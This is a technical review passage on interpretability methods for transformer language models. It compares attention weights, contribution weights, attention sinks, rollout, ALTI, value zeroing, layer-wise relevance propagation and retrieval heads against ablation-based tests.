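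Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) had already used the same normalised dot product in *How to Dissect a Muppet* to measure how much of BERT's token vectors comes from the input, the attention layers, the feed-forward networks and the model's fixed biases. The attention layers' share averaged no more than 0.3 at any depth, while the feed-forward networks' share was at least 0.4 in most layers. A token that dominates an attention layer's output may therefore account for little of the vector the next layer receives.

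Such shares may also differ between training runs of the same model. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, measured relative norms and cosines in translation models, including three that they trained on the same Russian–English data from different random starting points. These measurements could vary more between the three models than between models for different translation tasks. The measurements also tracked translation quality better over a whole test set than for single sentences.

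### Using distance instead of projection

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had already added direction in another way. They treat a token's contribution as large if its vector lies close to the layer's output. Let $y_i$ be that output after the layer has added the residual stream and normalised the sum, and let $t_{ij}$ be the part of it that comes from token $j$. The score within one layer is

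$$s_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

The subscript 1 marks the L1 norm. Ferrando and colleagues prefer it to Euclidean length because a few entries in these models have extreme values, which squaring would exaggerate.

Applied to the three-token example, without the residual stream or normalisation, this measure gives C a score of 1 and the others zero. A gets zero because it points away from the output. B points partly towards it but overshoots, so B's vector lies slightly further from the output than a vector of zeros would. With Euclidean distance, a token gets a positive score only if

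$$c_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|t_{ij}\|}{\|y_i\|}\right)^2$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the token's contribution weight to $y_i$. For B the right-hand side is 0.63, just above its contribution weight of 0.60. The distance measure can therefore drop a token that supplies more than half of the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance doesn't show whether a token reinforces or opposes the output, and that the distances don't sum to the output. The first objection is mostly right, since a vector opposing the output and one at right angles to it can both score zero. In the second, they overlook the rescaling that makes the scores sum to 1, although the scores still don't split the output into parts. Their formula for the distance-based measure also leaves out the attention weight, the residual stream and the normalisation, which Ferrando and colleagues include. Cunningham and Muça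 Cirone didn't test the two measures against each other.

Ferrando and colleagues provide separate evidence that direction matters. They compared a version of their measure based on Euclidean distance with the lengths of the same vectors, combining layers the same way for both. On film-review excerpts classified by BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with lengths. Distances did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. These tests removed words from the input and didn't alter value vectors, so they gave neither measure an advantage.

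### Tests in larger language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The texts were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, up to 512 tokens long. In each head, they scored a token by its average over all the queries that could attend to it:

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} |c_{ij}|$$

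Because of the absolute value, a token that strongly opposes the output also counts as important. The evaluation then zeroed the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens (comprehensiveness) or the bottom-ranked ones (sufficiency) and measured the rise in perplexity.

Contribution weights did best, followed by value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, then plain value-weighted attention, then attention weights. The order was the same on both datasets, except briefly in DeepSeek-7B on the web pages. Adding direction brought the largest gain. Dividing by the output's length helped only slightly, as expected, because the length is the same for every token and head at a given query. The division therefore can't reorder the tokens for that query, and only changes how much each query counts in the average.

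The advantage also appeared in tasks with right and wrong answers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed the lowest-ranked tokens while Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from benchmarks including MMLU (exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They could zero more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked the tokens by contribution weight.

Zeroing value vectors favors measures that use those vectors. If a token has a large attention weight but a short value vector, zeroing that vector barely changes the head's output, even if deleting the token would shift its weight to other tokens and change the output greatly. Attention's poor result is therefore partly a consequence of the test. The comparison between contribution weights and value-weighted attention is fairer because both use the value vectors. Value-weighted attention did worse,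 even though it equals the distance that a head's output moves when one token's value vector is zeroed.

The reason may be that the test zeroes many tokens at once. Two long vectors that cancel each other both have high value-weighted scores, but removing both changes nothing. The signed contribution weights of any group of tokens add up to the group's contribution, so removing tokens whose weights total 0.8 removes 80% of the output along its original direction. Taking absolute values, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do, loses some of this advantage.

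In the main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also protected sinks from removal, counting a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start token was above 0.95. Without this protection, zeroing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while zeroing those with the highest contribution weights produced a smoother decline. They see the collapse as a failure of attention, because it ranks meaningless tokens first. But a larger rise in perplexity counts as a better result on comprehensiveness, so by that measure attention had found the more important tokens. The claim that contribution weights are more faithful therefore holds for ordinary tokens but not for sinks.

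The collapse is surprising if sinks have value vectors close to zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so zeroing its value in an early layer also changes the token's own vector. Later layers may need that vector to form the sink, which could explain the collapse.

Other changes to the procedure made less difference. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the lowest-ranked tokens without protecting sinks, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early, because it has several sinks and most measures ranked some of them as unimportant. When they used one cut-off for the whole model instead of one per layer, the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic. Contribution weights still did best in most conditions, but by a smaller margin.

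### Which factor matters most

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's comparison of attention weights and value norms in Llama-3.1-8B also included direction. The table gives $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in contribution weights that each product of factors explains on FineWeb-Edu:

| Factors | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
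| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, knowing the direction as well as the attention weight is much more useful than knowing the length. For the first token, the attention weight provides very little information. The results on GSM8K were similar, with 0.863 instead of 0.834.

These figures describe which factors vary most. They are not independent evidence that contribution weights measure importance, because they predict the contribution weight itself, and all three factors together would give an $R^2$ of exactly 1 by definition. The factors also influence each other. A token with a large attention weight pulls the output towards its own direction, which raises its cosine. If a token has all of a head's weight, its cosine with the head's output is 1 whatever its value vector is.

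Including direction also concentrates the scores on fewer tokens. Excluding the first token, the average entropy in Llama-3.1-8B was 2.27 for contribution weights, compared with 2.61 for attention.

On average, the first token received 0.708 of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but had a contribution weight of 0.142, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe as a fivefold suppression. The average uses signed values, so it would also be small if large positive and negative contributions cancelled out.

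The table that contains these numbers has identical rows, to three decimal places, for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, although the two models have different entropies elsewhere in the paper. One row is probably a copying mistake, so the 0.142 may belong to only one of the models. According to the text, direction lowers the first token's share further than length does, but in the 1-billion-parameter model the share is higher with contribution weights (0.243) than with value-weighted attention (0.147).

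### Do sinks suppress other tokens?

On the passive view, a head attends to a sink to add almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also cancel part of what other tokens add. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw value vectors of five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, where the median cosine between the sink and other tokens was between −0.1 and −0.2. They too interpret it as a learned subtraction. There is therefore good evidence that the value vectors of sinks point slightly against those of other tokens, at least in these model families.

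A head that puts most of its weight on a sink still gives small weights to many other tokens. If those tokens' value vectors share a direction, their small contributions add up to what Cunningham and Muça Cirone call semantic drift. They propose that the sink's contribution, which points the opposite way, cancels this drift.

One experiment tested whether the sink's value matters by multiplying the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the model uses it. But the experiment changed only the vector's length, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from the vector's opposing direction. If sinks add a useful constant, as Sun and colleagues proposed, shortening the vector would also do harm. The first token's average contribution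 to a layer's output is positive, which fits a constant at least as well as it fits suppression. A better test would turn the vector in another direction while keeping its length.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's other main argument concerns the length of a head's output. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's attention weight, $s$ its projected value vector and $w$ the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. Then

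$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2\|s\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s \cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\|w\|^2$$

They found that $\|w\|$ and $s \cdot w$ stay roughly constant within a head, so the output's length depends mainly on $\alpha$. On a simple passive view, the output should be shortest when the sink takes all the weight. In the head they plotted, it was shortest at a weight well below 1. The formula puts the minimum at

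$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\|w\|^2 - s \cdot w}{\|w\|^2 - 2\,s \cdot w + \|s\|^2}$$

However, the minimum can be below 1 even when the sink doesn't oppose the other tokens. If $s$ and $w$ are at right angles, $s \cdot w$ is zero and $\alpha_{\min}$ is still below 1 for any sink with a nonzero value vector. The sink would have to point fairly strongly towards the other tokens for the minimum to reach 1.

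Suppose the ordinary value vectors have length 1, the sink's has length 0.1, and the cosines are those measured in Llama-3.1-8B. If the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over many tokens, $w$ has a length of about 0.45. The output is then shortest, at 0.08, when the sink's weight is 0.88. If the sink's value vector were at right angles to those of the other tokens, the minimum would be 0.098, at a weight of 0.95. The sink's opposing direction therefore makes the shortest output about a fifth shorter, but most of the fall from 0.45 comes from moving weight to a short vector, as the passive view holds.

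Cunningham and Muça Cirone also plotted one head's outputs against a cone that contains 90% of the non-sink value vectors. The shortest outputs lay outside the cone, and zeroing the sink's value moved them inside. This follows largely from geometry, because without the sink the output is a sum of the other value vectors with positive weights, and a sum of vectors inside a cone also lies inside it. The plot shows that the sink turns the shortest outputs away from the common direction, but not that this benefits the model.

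Several other results favour the passive view. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) concludes that the value matrix maps the sink's input almost to zero, so the sink adds no meaningful update. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tests the effect of zeroing the first token's value after the model has processed the prompt. When this was done only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, performance stayed about the same or improved slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the sink acts as a brake in those heads.

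Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the output of whole heads in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. On average across 14 models, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of its original level. The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was usually the best indicator of whether the head was inactive. Identifying inactive heads only by their attention to the first token missed more than 7% of them. These results confirm that many heads do little for a given text, but a head's output can be short either because its value vectors are short or because they cancel each other out.

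Results from models that process images suggest that no single account covers all sinks. In most of the models that combine images and text in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, sinks inside the image supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length despite their large attention weights, and removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. One exception was Gemma-4, whose image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found both sinks with short value vectors and sinks with longer ones in image-only transformers. Zeroing the short vectors changed the final image representations little, but replacing them with ordinary values was disruptive. Zeroing the longer vectors had a large effect.

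The same paper proves a limit that may explain why experiments on language models disagree. If a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of a head's attention, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$ and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\|\tilde{v}_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens can add at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink can cancel at most that much. With $V_{\max} = 1$, this limit is 0.05 when the sink has 95% of the weight and 0.5 when it has 50%. Suppression could therefore have a larger effect in heads with moderate sink weights, which the zeroing experiment with the 75% threshold did not change. The scaling experiment would have included these heads, because it changed the first token's value in every head of the affected layers.

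## Following a token's influence across layers

Contribution weights measure how much one attention layer takes from each position, but not what that position contains. By layer 20, the vector at position 5 holds what the residual stream has carried forward from word 5, mixed with information from many other words that the feed-forward networks have transformed.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of each word remains at its own position in BERT. They computed how sensitive each position's vector was to every input word, then calculated the share of the total sensitivity due to the word at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share at 30% of positions.

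The original word was still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then looked up the nearest word in the same text, which was the right one 93% of the time. So a late vector at position 5 usually identifies word 5, even though most of what influenced it came from other words.

### Multiplying attention through the layers

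Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a position's content that comes from another position. To allow for the residual stream, it averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every position keeping its own content. It then multiplies the layers together:

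$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $R_{ij}$ is the estimated share of word $j$ in the final vector at position $i$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from the word to the position and adds up the results.

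Suppose a model has two layers and reads three words. In layer 1, position 2 gives a weight of 0.9 to position 1 and 0.1 to itself, and position 3 gives 0.6 to position 1 and 0.4 to itself. After these weights are averaged with the identity matrix, position 2 consists of 0.45 of word 1 and 0.55 of word 2, and position 3 consists of 0.3 of word 1 and 0.7 of word 3. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after averaging. Word 1's share of the final vector at position 3 is then 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36.

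Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between a position and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so word 1 gets 0.4 through position 2 and 0.3 through position 3. These are the results for position 3:

| Measure | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
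| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Layer 2 puts most of its weight on position 2, but both methods rank word 2 last. They disagree about which word comes first.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and correlated the effect on the prediction with each method's ranking of the words. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word. On a larger model that classified film reviews, all three methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

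These early tests used models in which every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that generate text from left to right, both methods would favour the first tokens. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. If every layer gave the first token 70% of the attention, about the average in Llama-3.1-8B, rollout would move 35% of each position's remaining content to the first token at every layer. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together would have a share of about one millionth.

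*AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, adapted rollout to generative models and found large artefacts. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout found the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The paper did not test attention flow because the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length, which makes it impractical for large models.

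Like every method that multiplies layer-by-layer scores, rollout also assumes that a head copying from a position takes information from each word in the proportions the position contains. But a head might copy only the information that word 1 had left at position 2, for example that the subject is plural, and none from word 2 itself.

Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. Some current users claim less for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout scores as describing how attention connects positions, not how the model's vectors change.

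### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also showed that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. A head's value vectors have a fixed number of entries, 64 in BERT. If a text has more tokens than that, some of the value vectors must be combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the output. For a text of $n$ tokens and value vectors with $d_v$ entries, the number of independent directions in which the weights can move is at least

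$$n - d_v - 1$$

The formula subtracts 1 because the weights must still sum to 1. For 512 tokens in BERT, this gives 447 directions in which the weights can change without changing the head's output vector at all, or anything the model computes from it. By contrast, the alternative weights in the 2019 classifier experiments left one prediction almost unchanged.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which supports the view that attention to that token does nothing.

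However, effective attention can assign substantial weight to a token that the head hardly used. If two tokens have identical value vectors and a head gives one a weight of 0.9 and the other almost nothing, effective attention assigns about 0.45 to each. Effective attention weights can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

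*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues ignored how the model produces the weights. Queries and keys can't generate every possible set of weights, so whether the weights can be identified from the output also depends on the dimension of the key vectors. When other sets of weights would give the same output, nobody can infer from the output alone which set the model used. But the model did compute one particular set for the text, so the contributions $\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j$ are still real.

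### How much a layer mixes

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual stream is a guess. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the split instead. They extended their earlier work on vector lengths to the whole attention block, which consists of the attention layer, the residual stream and the normalisation that follows in BERT. Normalisation divides the whole sum by one number, so each token's part can be divided by it separately, and the decomposition remains exact. They then compared the part that comes from other positions with the part that comes from the position itself:

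$$\text{mixing ratio} = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from the position itself}\|}$$

The average ratio depends strongly on what the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 47.9% |
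| Attention weights, value vectors and residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The whole block, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The vectors in the residual stream are much longer than those attention adds to it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, which adds to the effect of the separator's short value vectors. The learned scaling in the normalisation step reduces attention's contribution a little further. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was higher at masked positions (19–30%) than overall (15–20%), which fits BERT's training task of filling in masked words.

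A lower ratio can change the ranking of words as well as their shares. In the two-layer example, a split of 20% attention and 80% residual stream would raise word 3's share to 0.74 and give words 1 and 2 a share of 0.13 each.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that a block keeps over 80% of a position's own content, while Brunner and colleagues found only 30.6% left after one layer. The figures differ partly because Brunner and colleagues added up the sensitivities to the other words one by one, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the other positions' combined vector, in which contributions can cancel. Small amounts of mixing also accumulate. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81% of a position's content, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end.

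*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises a further objection to the mixing ratio. After the first layer, a position's vector in the residual stream already contains context from earlier layers, but the ratio counts the whole vector as the position's own. A low ratio therefore shows only that one block changes the vector slightly, and the vector may still contain a lot of context.

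### ALTI and value zeroing

Ferrando and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights with their distance-based scores, which already include the residual stream and normalisation. With $C^{(l)}$ for the matrix of scores in layer $l$, their method, ALTI, computes

$$R = C^{(L)}\,C^{(L-1)} \cdots C^{(1)}$$

For BERT classifying film-review excerpts, comprehensiveness was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with integrated gradients, 0.174 with GlobEnc (which combines vector lengths with rollout) and 0.074 with rollout alone. On average across the models and datasets, ALTI was 58% better than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness and 38% better on sufficiency. These 2022 results show that a method's performance depends heavily on which scores it multiplies across layers.

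ALTI's explanations also varied less than gradient-based ones across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points. Ferrando and colleagues see this as robustness, but models that make the same predictions may still rely on different words. ALTI's main limitation is that it stops at the last layer's vectors and leaves out the classifier that turns them into an answer. Its explanation is therefore the same for every possible answer, so it can't show why a model chose one word over another.

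ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks, which contain most of a transformer layer's parameters. Value zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces, includes them by running the layer again. It sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in all heads of one layer, leaves the queries and keys alone, and compares the layer's new output at position $i$ with the original:

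$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(y_i,\; y_i^{(v_j = 0)}\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of the whole layer, after its feed-forward network. The score is 0 if token $j$ has no effect on the direction of the output.

The main test used sentences in which one word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT almost always chose the right form, so it must have used these cue words. Value zeroing gave the cue words higher scores than the other layer-by-layer methods that track mixing did, while raw attention did worse than random scores at ranking them.

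To rank input words, the paper used rollout to combine each measure's scores across layers, then compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word. For a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, the rank correlation was 0.31 for value zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI, 0.14 for value-weighted attention and −0.07 for raw attention. Even value zeroing's correlation is weak. Including the residual stream and normalisation in the value-weighted scores lowered their correlation to −0.17, so a more complete description of the block didn't produce a better ranking.

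### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score for one answer and distributes it backwards through the network, so unlike ALTI, it can explain a particular answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its central principle as conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the score being explained. In a linear layer, each input to a unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the unit's value. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and its two inputs contributed 8 and 2, they receive 4 and 1.

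Attention is harder, because each term is a product of a weight and a value. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance equally between the two. The weight's half goes back through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there in equal parts to the query and the key. With $s_{ij}$ for the score before the softmax and $\mathcal{R}$ for relevance, the softmax rule is

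$$\mathcal{R}(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(\mathcal{R}(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij}\sum_n \mathcal{R}(\alpha_{in})\Big)$$

The subtraction accounts for competition between tokens. *AttnLRP* attributes a prediction to the input and to vectors inside the model, using about as much computation as one backward pass. In tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and other models, Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives.

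*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. The comparison uses BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (short) and IMDB (long). The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores and its deletion score, which is the difference between the model's outputs when words are removed least relevant first and when they are removed most relevant first. Higher is better for both measures.

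| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP has a clear advantage only in the correlation on SST. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking did much worse in the deletion test than either form of LRP, probably because long reviews contain more redundant words.

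Changes in attention may still matter despite the SST result. Leave-one-out removes a word and reruns the model, so the attention weights can change. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's errors partly to its softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation near the original scores. Removing a word can change the weights far more than this approximation predicts. Treating the weights as constants avoids this error, but it also ignores any effect of changes in the weights.

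You et al. also found that AttnLRP's equal division depends on the order of multiplication. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) pointed out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the encoding of word positions, which broke conservation. AttnLRP nevertheless remains in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules to score tokens in models that combine text with other kinds of input.

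### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Rollout, ALTI, value zeroing and CP-LRP all take the attention weights as given. But a token can also matter by changing where other tokens attend. Suppose a change to one word gives a head new weights $\alpha'_{ij}$ and new projected value vectors $\tilde{v}'_j$. The change in the head's output splits exactly into two parts:

$$o'_i - o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(\tilde{v}'_j - \tilde{v}_j) \;+\; \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,\tilde{v}'_j$$

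A method that holds the weights fixed can capture only the first sum. The second sum can be large even if the changed word's value vector adds nothing to the output, because changing the word may also change the query or a key.

The same gap affected early attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features lead to its answer. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic concede that fixing the attention patterns had made their earlier graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph linked the letter B in the question directly to the answer, but didn't show why the model had attended to B instead of A or C.

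### Explaining the attention scores themselves

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by breaking down the score before the softmax. They first write the vector at each position as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a vector with only a few active features. If $f_m$ and $f_n$ are feature directions, $a_m$ is how active a feature is at the query's position and $b_n$ how active one is at the key's, the score becomes

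$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\; f_m W_{QK} f_n^{\top} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the attention score shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers it. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to every link in the graph, to find out which heads' scores need explaining.

In the multiple-choice example, the question was when the Second World War ended, and option B was 1945. The relevant heads attended to B's text because it carried features that represented "correct answer". Weakening these features in B's text and adding them to the text of A or C changed the model's answer.

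Another prompt asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answered "Yes", but it answered "No" when the question said red. In both cases, tracing information through the values led back mostly to the word "banana", with no clear reason for the different answers. The difference was in which heads attended to "banana". One group attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they didn't. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention then moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An explanation based on values alone would have missed the colour word's effect on the answer.

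The interventions also showed how redundant attention can be. In a prompt where the model had to repeat the name of "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to prevent the repetition. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that some heads normally compensate for others. Testing one head at a time would therefore underestimate the heads' combined effect.

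The method explains a token's attention score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Finding out what kept those scores low still requires inspection by hand. The analysis of these examples also ignored the effect of word position, and in the multiple-choice case the error terms hid how the model had recognised the correct answer. The evidence comes from selected prompts in one model, but the interventions make it stronger than a correlation between two rankings.

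Two papers from 2026 divide attention scores in other ways. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) find small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, and some of these groups correspond to categories of meaning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into components and writes each score as a sum over pairs of components. Its formula includes the effect of the distance between two tokens.

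Many current tools still hold attention fixed because doing so keeps the links in a graph linear and easy to add up. *ADAG* (2026), which labels the parts of attribution graphs automatically, blocks gradients through queries and keys. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention as a constant in graphs built with the public library Circuit-Tracer. A token with no link to the answer in such a graph may still have determined which other tokens the model attended to.

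## Testing attention against ablation in large language models

Someone reading a chatbot's answer may want to know which passage of a document it came from. Attention weights could indicate this with little computation if they predicted how the answer changes when that passage is removed. Attention averaged over all heads predicts this well in some large language models and badly in others. Certain heads predict it much better than the average does.

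### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from the place they attend to. They hid a short sentence, the needle, in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only the needle could answer. A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, then

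$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using models from four families. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original.

The score describes only where a head attends, so ablation was used to check whether the heads matter. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while masking random heads lowered it much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Answers given without written reasoning hardly changed, probably because the model was relying on memory.

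Attention in retrieval heads also helps explain errors. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink. In other cases they were active but focused on the wrong part of the text. A large weight from a retrieval head is therefore good evidence of where the model is copying from, but that passage may be the wrong one.

The score counts only literal copying, so it misses a head that attends to "the French capital" when the model writes "Paris". *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly the vectors they write push the model towards the correct answer. In most of the models tested, removing the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones almost to zero. In most models, the heads ranked highest by attention alone were less important.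 Removing the heads at the bottom of the logit-contribution ranking did little harm, although their effects on the answer's score were also large in absolute terms.

*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) makes a similar distinction in models that process images, between heads that attend to the right image and heads that write recoverable information about it into the residual stream. Of the 100 heads best at attending to the right image, only 35 to 47 were also among the 100 best at writing. So even when a head attends to the right image, its attention weights don't show what it adds to the residual stream.

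### Receiver heads in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked which of those steps matter. They studied 20 reasoning traces, averaging 144 sentences each, that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten difficult mathematics problems. For each attention head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from later sentences at least four away. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few sentences.

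They compared these scores with a causal measure based on resampling. To test a sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, they kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The difference between the two sets shows how much the sentence changed what came later. The model writes all the text, so the inputs are not unusual.

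The rank correlation between receiver-head attention to a sentence and that sentence's effect on later sentences averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's later predictions changed. Receiver-head attention had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure.

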